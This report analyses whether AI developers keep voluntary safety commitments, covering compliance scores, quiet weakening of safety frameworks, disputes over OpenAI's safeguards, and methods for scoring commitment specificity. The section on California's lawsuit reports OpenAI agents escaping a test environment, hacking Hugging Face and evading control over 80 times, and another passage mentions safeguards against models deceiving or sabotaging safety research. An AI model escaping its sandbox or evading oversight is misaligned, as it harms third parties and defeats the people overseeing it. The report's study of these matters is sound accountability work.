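| Sharing information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had a qualifying arrangement with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
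| Using AI on society's challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding people who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Wang and colleagues give the last figure inconsistently, as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference comes from Palantir, which has all three points for weight security in the detailed charts but is listed in the text among the eleven companies with none. Only 17% is consistent with eleven companies scoring zero, since the other five earned eight of the 48 available points.

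The study also scores commitments inconsistently when they don't apply to a company. A company with no audio or image models gets all four points for marking AI-generated content, which adds 13 percentage points to its total. A company that largely doesn't develop models can still get zero for protecting weights, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this commitment makes little sense for such companies.

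Vague promises were sometimes easier to satisfy. When the wording gave no standard, the researchers awarded the point for a constructive step, even if the company was also doing something that worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. A stricter scorer could have given Meta a zero without misreading the commitment.

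Companies sometimes judged themselves more favourably than the researchers did. Meta counted its publications about its models as information sharing, while the researchers credited only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its programme for rewarding people who find security flaws, but got no point because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

Companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. That would be a selection effect, which the study can't rule out because nobody scored the companies before they signed.

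### The promise to publish a framework

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check. Zhu counts twelve developers that had published one by September 2026. Ten of them were among the 16 original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI.

The other six original signatories are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. By Zhu's count, they have broken their promise to publish a framework by the French summit. A framework kept private or shown only to a regulator would not satisfy that promise. The count depends on what Zhu accepts as a framework, and under a looser definition one or two of the six might have kept the promise.

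xAI shows how little the promise demanded. It had a draft out on 10 February 2025, as the summit opened, and replaced it ten days later with a version that differed in only one material way.

### Promises that changed after publication

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. In *Silent Revision*, the study containing that count, Zhu mainly tried to measure how often companies do this and whether they tell their readers. Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with the accompanying changelogs and announcements, and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies.

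For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one. A change counted as material if it altered at least one of six things:

- the commitment's scope;
- its threshold or trigger;
- who has to act;
- how firmly the wording binds;
- what the company will disclose;
- what happens as a result.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn about the change. An account might identify the change and its direction, mention only the general area, or omit the change.

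OpenAI's 2025 revision contained 42 material changes. OpenAI's account of the revision identified 18 of them, referred vaguely to 14 and omitted ten. Zhu's strict "silent revision rate" counts both the vague and the omitted changes, giving 24 ÷ 42, or 57%. The lenient rate counts only the omitted changes, giving 10 ÷ 42, or 24%.

Across the eight revisions that came with an account, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. Long accounts were hardly better than short ones. Listing changes one by one seemed to help, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to give reasons for a material change to their framework, but not to list what changed. Silence about changes was no less common in the revisions published after the law took effect.

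Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. By the strict measure, companies made 70% of these changes quietly, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened commitments.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, the share of changes that were weakenings falls to 48%. That is probably too generous to the companies, because a new commitment can be trivial, but a company that drops one promise and adds another has not only weakened its policy.

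| AI developer | White House score | Revisions traced | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Meta | 67% | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Naver | Did not sign | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 |

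The totals depend partly on how much each company had written and how often it revised. Zhu also traced only two of Anthropic's seven revisions. For the other five, Anthropic published a redline (a copy of the text with every edit marked).

Zhu was the only human coder. A version of Claude did the first pass, and other Claude models checked the results. Claude is made by Anthropic, a company in the sample, though Anthropic's figures are among the least flattering in the study. The checks agreed closely on which changes were material and whether they weakened a commitment, but much less on whether a company had fully announced a change or only hinted at it. The finding about weakening is therefore firmer than the exact rate of silent changes.

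### What the companies rewrote

Zhu took some examples from Stelling and colleagues' lists of the changes that two companies made between versions of their frameworks. Several examples come from the third version of Google DeepMind's framework. Previously, the company set one danger threshold at AI "substantially accelerating" research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The third version compares the pace only with "historical rates". Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its danger levels, but the revision removed the number that an outsider could have checked.

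The same version dropped the list of sources that Google DeepMind would use to monitor models after release. It also allowed the company, when deciding whether to release a model, to consider how much risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose. The next revision, by contrast, strengthened ten commitments and loosened six.

OpenAI promised in its first framework to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The second framework makes outside evaluation optional. Under a footnote in the second version, OpenAI will ordinarily add no new safety measures when it makes a smaller or adapted version of a model below the "high" danger level. None of the twelve items in the second version's changelog mentions either change.

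xAI changed its commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards, so that it no longer depended on external testers. It has published no account of any of its four revisions, so it has given no reason for this one. Meta's revision is the clearest counterexample to the general pattern, since it strengthened slightly more commitments than it loosened.

In nine cases, companies replaced a file with changed text but kept the same version label or web address. Two of these replacements materially altered a commitment, so people who downloaded the same framework at different times could have different versions of it.

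### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the most consequential revision in 2026. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's earlier promise to pause, whatever its rivals did, if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version also separated what Anthropic commits to do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic openly defended the change, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful rivals carried on. This is a serious argument, but it applied equally well in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A promise to stop regardless of rivals matters most when rivals are not stopping, so outsiders who relied on it lost its protection in the situation it was meant for.

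Zhu counts the removal as an announced weakening because Anthropic explained it at length. In the same revision, Anthropic also dropped a commitment to maintain a list of abilities that might call for stronger safeguards, and moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document. Anthropic identified neither change in its account of the revision, and didn't publish a redline for it, though it was the largest revision Anthropic has made.

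None of this breached a commitment, because the promise to pause was conditional and the Seoul commitments let companies change their approach if they explain why. But nobody can now find out whether Anthropic would have kept the promise.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. Within days, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules and therefore violating SB 53, which had taken effect five weeks earlier.

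OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing a model. OpenAI disputes the claim that it violated California's new AI safety law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

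OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied and that the Midas Project had misread the framework. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report that accompanied the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous.

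OpenAI and The Midas Project disagree about what triggers the duty. The required act and OpenAI's rating of the model were both clear enough, but readers could not tell from the rating alone whether the duty applied. OpenAI's clarification doesn't settle this, because it came out with the model and so can't show what the company meant when it wrote the framework. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

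Even if OpenAI is reading its own rule correctly, the rule applies only if the model has long-range autonomy, and OpenAI judged that itself. It decided that the model doesn't, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group. It also acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already led the world on a benchmark of autonomous work.

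The office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. No public enforcement over GPT-5.3-Codex had followed by early December 2026.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a second accusation in September, about OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that under this framework OpenAI will assess each new model in four categories of risk, including loss of control, and assign it a tier from one to three in each.

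OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The safety reports for all three contained no tiers. OpenAI did assess GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific regulations. That reply doesn't explain the missing tiers. Outsiders can easily confirm that the public reports contain none, but they can't tell whether OpenAI assigned them internally. If it did, the dispute would be about whether it had to publish them.

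This promise is much clearer than the one at issue in February because it specifies an actor, a trigger (each new model) and a result that either exists or doesn't. The Midas Project could make its case using only the framework and three safety reports, without a theory about autonomy.

### California's lawsuit

California did take OpenAI to court in November, but over a different matter. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bonta's office investigated and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

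The suit, filed on 16 November, rests on California's unfair competition law and on the claim that OpenAI is a "public nuisance" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). Neither ground is specific to AI. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* includes both grounds but not SB 53.

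OpenAI's promises are still central to the case. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face raised the alarm. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

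OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He listed steps OpenAI has taken since July, including stronger safeguards and published technical reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said that OpenAI had worked constructively with Attorney General Bonta's office, but Bonta accuses the company of withholding details of the incidents.

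Before July, a scorer working from public documents could have given OpenAI credit for describing a secure test environment. In the White House study, OpenAI earned two of the three points for weight security, partly because it had described a secure research environment and access controls. Those points concern the protection of model weights, and the hack doesn't show that anyone stole any. But it does show that a company's security can be far from what the company described, which makes published evidence a weak basis for a verdict of "kept".

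### Counting the cases

The table brings these cases together. For the White House commitments, each case is one company's score on one indicator, and the table leaves out Palantir's three doubtful points.

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Kept, on public evidence | About 250 of 480 White House scores; 10 of 16 original Seoul signatories published a framework |
| Broken, on the plain text | 6 of 16 original Seoul signatories, on Zhu's count |
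| Rewritten | 230 framework commitments weakened, removed or relocated, at seven companies |
| Disputed | 3, all involving OpenAI: safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, missing risk tiers, and the security of its testing |
| Unverifiable | About 230 of 480 White House scores |

These numbers can't be combined into a compliance rate, because the rows count different things and the "kept" row includes points for promises that didn't apply. The "unverifiable" row probably also contains some broken promises.

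The "broken" row is short partly because outsiders can tell whether a promise was broken in so few cases. All six entries come from one promise with a date and a visible result. The "disputed" row is short because a dispute arises only when somebody reads a framework closely and publishes an accusation, or when an incident exposes what happened inside the company. The Midas Project and the attorney general have concentrated on OpenAI, which also has the highest White House score, so its three disputes don't show that it keeps its word less often than the other developers. None of the three has yet led to a ruling.

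## Where would automated text scores mislead on safety frameworks?

To test whether AI developers keep specific promises more often than vague ones, a researcher would have to score hundreds of sentences, and more after each revision. Software could do that in seconds. But researchers designed most text scores for annual reports, and the scores depend on features such as sentence length, modal verbs and names, so a safety framework can score as specific while promising very little.

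### Three sentences

Scoring a few real sentences by hand shows where the problems lie.

- In the seventh White House commitment of 2023, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The sentence goes on to list four more aims, including managing the risks of AI.
- Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the "High" danger level "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release.
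- In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." A Risk Report is Anthropic's assessment of how dangerous its models are and how well it has limited the danger.

OpenAI's wording may not last. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework in August. Anthropic's sentence comes from version 3.4 of its policy, which the company still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

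The table applies the formulas from earlier sections to each full sentence. The figures are this report's own illustration, not published results.

| Score | White House, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 33 | 22 | 9 |
| Words of three or more syllables | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Fog | 25.3 | 16.1 | 3.6 |
| Weak modal words | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong modal words | 0% | 4.5% ("must") | 11.1% ("will") |
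| Uncertainty words | 3.0% ("risks") | 4.5% ("risk") | 11.1% ("Risk") |
| Names and figures, without stop words | 0% | 0% | 0% or 20% |

Anthropic's last score depends on the software, because "every 3-6 months" is an interval rather than a calendar date, and only some programs mark intervals. If the program marks it, the sentence has one marked item among five words.

Applying the seven-question checklist to each sentence on its own gives a fuller picture. "Open" marks a question that the sentence doesn't settle.

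| Question | White House, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Settled | Settled | Settled |
| What do they do? | Open | Open: any safeguards that work well enough | Settled: publish a report |
| What triggers the duty? | Does not arise | Open: "High" needs a definition | Does not arise |
| What threshold applies? | Open | Open: "sufficiently" | Open: no minimum content |
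| By when? | Open | Settled: before release | Settled: every three to six months |
| What evidence? | Open | Open | Settled: the published report |
| What exceptions? | Open: "generally" may allow some | Settled: none | Settled: none |
| Settled questions | 1 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 6 |

Fog and the strong modal list rank the three real sentences in the same order as the checklist, but only by luck. The invented sentence "We will keep children safe" has a Fog score of 2.0 and 20% strong modal words. It scores better than all three real sentences on both measures, even though it is too vague for anyone to say exactly what would break it.

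The other scores do worse. The weak modal list doesn't distinguish between the sentences at all, because it leaves out "generally", the most obvious hedge among them. The uncertainty list reverses the checklist's order and rates Anthropic's promise as the least certain, because "risk" is on the list. That word often expresses doubt about the business in an annual report, but it is the subject of a safety framework, so the list would mostly measure how often a company mentions its topic.

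### Names and dates that promise nothing

OpenAI writes that its security practices "align with" recognised standards, and gives FedRAMP, SOC2, ISO 27001 and NIST SP 800-53 as examples. If a program marked all four as names, the sentence would score about 24%, more than Anthropic's dated promise. But a company could claim to "align with" a standard without passing an audit against it. A page later, OpenAI makes a more useful promise that outside auditors will regularly check its security, but that sentence scores zero because it has no names or figures.

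Software also counts a company's own name as a specific detail. "Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" makes the same promise as the version with "we", but it scores 17% instead of 0%, or 33% instead of 20% if the program counts the interval. A developer that writes "we" would therefore look vaguer than one that uses its name.

Whole-document scores have a similar flaw. Anthropic's policy runs to 21 pages, and a history of its revisions takes up most of the last four. That history has nine dated entries, which the table of contents repeats. None of those 18 dates commits Anthropic to anything, and each revision would add two more.

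A target date may not be a promise. Anthropic lists safety goals with target dates in its Frontier Safety Roadmap but describes them as "not hard commitments". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic thinks falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company. In May 2026, Anthropic moved the target for the first phase of its experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September so that it could concentrate on other security work (Anthropic, 2026).

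Target dates still mean something, though. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on 6 October the company finished a system for testing its safeguards, almost three months early. But a text score would not distinguish these goals from the promise to publish Risk Reports. A researcher who then recorded the moved date as a broken promise would be wrong, because Anthropic had declined to promise that date.

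The same policy has a table with Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in the next. For the higher danger thresholds, the recommendations would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", a demanding level defined by the research organisation RAND. A program that merged the columns would credit Anthropic with a standard it hasn't promised to meet.

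### What the sentence leaves to the rest of the document

Deleting the tables would avoid that mistake, and Li did so before scoring annual reports, where tables mostly contain financial accounts. But the main table in OpenAI's framework lists the danger thresholds and the safeguards each one requires, so deleting it would leave the most specific part of the document out of the score.

Automated scores can also mislead when a policy defines terms that sound vague. Anthropic promises an outside review whenever a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted". A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Models cross it, for instance, if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A report is "significantly redacted" if the company's own officers, its board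 or its Long-Term Benefit Trust judge that outsiders can't properly assess Anthropic's conclusions from the public version. The first term is therefore much more precise than it looks, while the second leaves the decision largely to the company.

Numbers can also be ambiguous. The other way to cross the threshold is for AI to speed up progress dramatically, which Anthropic described in version 3.0 as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) later explained that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers.

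Doubling the rate of progress could produce much larger gains than doubling researchers' productivity, because progress need not double when one of its inputs does. In the current version's example, more computing power and better algorithms normally make training nine times more effective each year. Doubling that rate of progress would give two years' gains in one, making training 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective.

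Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised the threshold again in July, writing that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each revision also changes when the company must bring in an outside reviewer. A program that compared only the sentence about reviews across versions wouldn't detect the change.

In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It also acknowledged that its policy had defined the interval ambiguously, and said the new version fixed the ambiguity.

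It is harder to find what OpenAI means by "sufficiently." In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says the framework sets "stronger requirements" for what the term means. An appendix lists possible safeguards and ways to test them but gives no passing marks, and OpenAI warns against treating it as a checklist. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse.

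OpenAI's framework requires staff to choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach, and to compile information about the safeguards in a Safeguards Report for the company's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI promises to publish information about the safeguards, but may summarise or redact it. A vague sentence in the public framework could therefore rest on an exact internal number that a program scoring the framework's text would miss.

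Exceptions can be just as far from the commitments they affect. OpenAI's sentence contains none, but an appendix gives the chief executive or a delegate the job of "making all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". OpenAI could argue that this covers only the risk that remains once the safeguards are good enough. A critic could answer that leaders who may reject the advisory group's findings can also decide what counts as good enough. The framework doesn't state which provision takes priority, and a sentence-by-sentence score wouldn't show that the two are connected.

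### "Should", "and" and "or"

A score based on modal words may rate a looser rule as firmer. OpenAI's first framework (2023) said that "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed." A strict reader would call that a ban on releasing anything riskier, yet the sentence has no strong modal words. The 2025 sentence has "must", but it allows OpenAI to release a model at the "High" level if the company judges the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI changed the rule partly because it had come to see a flaw in the old test, which repeated the evaluations on the model with its safeguards in place. That may be a good reason, but the 2025 sentence would still score as firmer.

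"Should" is on neither the weak nor the strong list, so it always scores zero, though its force varies a lot. The researchers who scored the White House commitments treated "should include" as a duty. Anthropic's policy uses "should" to advise the industry ("a frontier developer should make a strong argument") and, a few pages later, uses "should not" to rule out outside reviewers who depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. OpenAI states what appears to be the same safeguards standard with "must" in one section and "should" in an appendix.

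The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose because the wording of OpenAI's table left it unclear whether the safeguards for "High" cybersecurity ability depend on long-range autonomy. The risk column describes a danger that arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The safeguards column requires protection against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, before large-scale internal use, but doesn't mention autonomy.

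OpenAI reads the condition as carrying over from one column to the next. A separate table partly supports this reading, because it requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has long-range autonomy and also reaches "High" in any main category. Writing "only if" in the safeguards column would have settled the question. OpenAI prints "OR" in capitals between alternative thresholds elsewhere in the same table, so it knew how to make the logic explicit. Every score in the example would be the same under either reading.

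### Writing for machine readers

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* that companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process and used fewer words that algorithms would count as negative. They estimated each company's machine readership from downloads by machines and share ownership by investors equipped with AI.

Cao and colleagues used the 2011 publication of Loughran and McDonald's word lists to test whether companies adapt their language to machine readers. They found that companies avoided words on the negative list, which algorithms would penalise, more than words that only older dictionaries meant for human readers counted as negative. A general shift towards more cheerful language should have reduced both kinds. Speech-analysis software also rated managers as sounding more positive and excited at companies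 with many machine readers.

Cao and colleagues also used the 2018 arrival of the language model BERT as a test, and the results supported the same explanation. So replacing a word list with a program that understands context doesn't solve the problem. In a summary of their research, they warned that this feedback could lead to "manipulation and collusion".

Their evidence concerns tone in company reports, not specificity in safety frameworks, and nobody has shown that AI developers write for text scores, though it would be easy to do. Another invented promise is "In 2027, from London to Seoul, the company will always empower trust and safety teams." Excluding stop words, a third of its words are names or dates, and 13% of all its words are strong modals. It scores higher than the three real sentences on both measures but promises no more than the White House sentence.

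Simply adding up the checklist answers can also mislead. The invented promise specifies who acts and the date, and it has no exceptions, so it scores three out of six, a higher rate than OpenAI's sentence. A scorer should therefore check first whether the text names an act that an observer could recognise, because a date adds nothing without one.

AI developers are unusually well placed to raise their own scores, because they make the language models that researchers might use as scorers. A company could run a draft framework through its own model and revise the wording until the score improved.

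### What language models fix

Language models correct many of the errors in the example. A good one can recognise that "generally" weakens a promise, that "Risk Report" is a title and that "align with" is weaker than "comply with". If it has the whole document, it can look up "highly capable" and connect OpenAI's "must" to the provision on final decisions. A researcher can also ask it the seven questions instead of using a proxy such as sentence length.

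These models are also better at applying a fixed set of questions than at inventing their own categories, according to *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026). In that study, the best models agreed with a standard set by two experts 87% to 93% of the time. The study used transcripts about humanitarian needs, which may be easier to code than clauses drafted by lawyers.

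Results on legal and policy text are mixed. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of AI incidents, cites a 2024 article by Jonathan Choi in which GPT-4 did about as well as human coders in legal research. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Gielens and colleagues on social policy debates. They found that GPT-4 Turbo was accurate overall but recognised some types of argument much better than others, and they recommended that people check the results before using them.

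*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), the test closest to safety frameworks, had the least encouraging results. It compared language models' scores for AI safety documents with experts' scores. On a five-point scale, the two differed by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average, enough to move a document from the middle of the scale to near one end. The experts mostly agreed with one another, so consistent scoring was possible. The study suggests that the models lacked worked examples and detailed scoring rules, which researchers could supply.

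Even a model that read the text perfectly couldn't report an internal safeguard level that OpenAI hasn't published, or determine which reading of the cybersecurity row OpenAI intended. If it confidently picks one reading, it makes an ambiguous rule look settled. Asking the same model again tests whether it is consistent, but not whether two careful people would agree.

### Checking a model against people

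Before using a model on every framework, researchers would need people to independently code a sample of the same sentences. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) recommends testing each model on the exact coding scheme it will use, because the best and worst models differed far more than the best model and the best human did. It also recommends dividing the work by question. If a model is reliable on "By when?" but poor on "What exceptions?", people should answer the second question.

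Overall accuracy can hide a model's failure to find rare but important clauses. Suppose six sentences in a sample of 300 let leaders override a safeguard. A model that finds three of the six and makes no other mistakes is 99% accurate, but it has missed half of the clauses that matter most. Researchers should therefore report recall (the share of real cases the model found) and precision (the share of flagged cases that were real). They should also add override clauses to the test sample, since six are too few for a reliable estimate.

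Agreement between human coders also needs careful interpretation, because it can vary by question. In *The Law of Stop*, two coders agreed on 91% of incidents in a preliminary screen, 80% when coding how someone stopped the AI system, and 60% when answering a question about feasibility. In safety frameworks, coders may well agree more on a promise's date than on whether its threshold is clear.

A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, adjusts for agreement that would happen by chance:

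kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each label 90% of sentences "vague", they will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree 91% of the time, kappa is 0.5. The two scorers in the White House study agreed much less often, but their kappa is also about 0.5 because their scores were more evenly split. *The Law of Stop* recommends reading kappa alongside the raw agreement rate, because kappa can look low despite high agreement when most cases fall into one category.

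Human coders can agree strongly and still be wrong. According to *Agreement Is Not Quality*, coders sometimes share an overly cautious interpretation, and a model may then choose the more appropriate code. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared its three human coders' labels with ones that experts had made earlier. The coders disagreed with the experts no more often than with one another, which supports using them as a benchmark. By the same test, a model wouldn't be a suitable replacement for human coders of safety frameworks if it disagreed with them much more often than they disagreed with one another.

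Disagreements between human and model answers are worth reading. In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026), a researcher compared people's and a model's answers about online shops' privacy policies and recorded the reason for each difference. A second researcher reviewed those decisions. For safety frameworks, the reasons would show whether the model had misread a sentence, overlooked a definition or found a real ambiguity. If the text is ambiguous, the right code is "open", regardless of which answer the person or the model gave.

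Cases where all the coders agree need checking too, because several coders can make the same mistake. *The Law of Stop* included an audit of a sample of agreed cases, and its author changed any coding they disagreed with. For a study of AI developers, the auditor should not know which company wrote each sentence or whether it kept the promise, because knowing how the company behaved might make a sentence seem vaguer.

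## Does specificity predict compliance among AI developers?

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing how specific AI developers' commitments are with what the companies then did. Wang and colleagues recorded compliance with the White House commitments but didn't rate how specific each one was. Stelling and colleagues rated the wording of safety frameworks without checking what the companies did. Zhu traced how developers rewrote their commitments but didn't examine whether they honoured them.

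Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be "precise and specific" because vague wording made compliance hard to judge and left companies and the public likely to interpret the same promise differently. These are good reasons to want precise commitments, but they aren't evidence that companies keep precise commitments more often than vague ones.

The published scores allow two rough comparisons, one between commitments and one between companies. Each has only eight data points, so both are illustrations rather than tests.

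### Do the more specific White House commitments score higher?

The table ranks the eight 2023 commitments by the share of applicable checklist questions that their wording settles. The wording comes from the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and the compliance scores are Wang and colleagues' averages for 16 companies. No second coder has checked the ranking.

| Commitment | Questions settled | What the wording leaves open | Compliance score |
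|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 5 of 7 | How "robust" the marks must be; by when | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 4 of 7 | Which releases are "significant"; by when; what a company may withhold | 64% |
| Red-teaming | 4 of 7 | Which releases are "major"; how much testing; by when | 35% |
| Rewarding people who report flaws | 3 of 6 | How large a reward; by when; what evidence | 34% |
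| Protecting model weights | 3 of 6 | How secure; by when; what evidence | 17% |
| Sharing information about risks | 2 of 6 | How much; by when; what evidence; what exceptions | 53% |
| Using AI on society's challenges | 2 of 6 | Which act; how much; by when; what evidence | 35% |
| Research on societal risks | 1 of 6 | Everything except who acts | 55% |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Here it is 0.27. With eight items, it would have to be at least 0.738 or at most −0.738 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so these data are consistent with either a modest link or none.

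Even the 0.27 correlation depends on one commitment, marking AI-generated content, which comes first in both orderings. Without it, the correlation is −0.11. Half the companies got full marks for that commitment because they make no audio or image models, but the other half still averaged 84%, so it would come first anyway. The ordering also depends on judgement: if a second coder thought that "major" and "significant" releases were clear enough, the correlation would fall to 0.21.

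The compliance scores involve similar choices. Under the commitment on reporting flaws, a company can either set up a bounty, contest or prize, or add its AI systems to an existing bounty programme. Wang and colleagues scored the two options separately, so a company that did only one got half marks. Eight of the 16 companies did at least one. If either option is enough to comply, compliance with this commitment was 50% instead of 34%. The correlation between specificity and compliance is 0.27 either way.

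These scores may depend more on whether outsiders can see compliance than on how specific the commitment is. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, which outsiders can't observe. A zero for bounties is better evidence of a broken promise than a zero for weight security, because a company that wants outsiders to report flaws has to tell them about the reward.

### Do companies with higher-scoring frameworks comply more?

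Eight companies have both a framework score from Stelling and colleagues and a White House compliance score from Wang and colleagues.

| Company | Framework score | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

The rank correlation is 0.86, above the 0.738 needed for statistical significance with eight companies. Taken at face value, this means that developers with more detailed frameworks also tend to keep their promises better.

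But both scores depend on what companies publish, so a company that writes a lot in public about its safety work would do well on both, even if it behaved no better than one that published less. Openness may not explain everything, though. The White House commitment most directly about openness is public reporting, and companies' scores on it have a correlation of only 0.23 with their framework scores.

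The Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored are also too recent to predict the compliance scores. They date from spring 2025, while the compliance scores cover documents published by the end of 2024. The framework and compliance scores concern different promises, and the framework score measures much besides specificity, such as whether a company has an internal audit team.

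Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accounts for part of the pattern. Its six members were the six highest-scoring companies in Wang and colleagues' study, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. They are also the top six in the table above. The Forum publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. Among the six members, the correlation falls to 0.66, below the 0.886 needed for significance in a sample of six.

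### Breaches that outsiders miss

A larger sample would not fix these problems if outsiders notice some kinds of breach more often than others. As an invented example, suppose companies make 100 specific promises and 100 vague ones.

| | Specific promises | Vague promises |
|---|---|---|
| Promises that companies break | 20% | 40% |
| Share of those breaches that outsiders catch | 80% | 20% |
| Breaches on record | 16% | 8% |

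In this example, companies break vague promises twice as often as specific ones, but the record shows them breaking specific promises twice as often. At these rates, the record will wrongly show specific promises being broken more often whenever outsiders are more than twice as likely to catch a specific breach as a vague one. Such a difference in detection is plausible, since a missed deadline is much easier to spot than a failure to "advance privacy".

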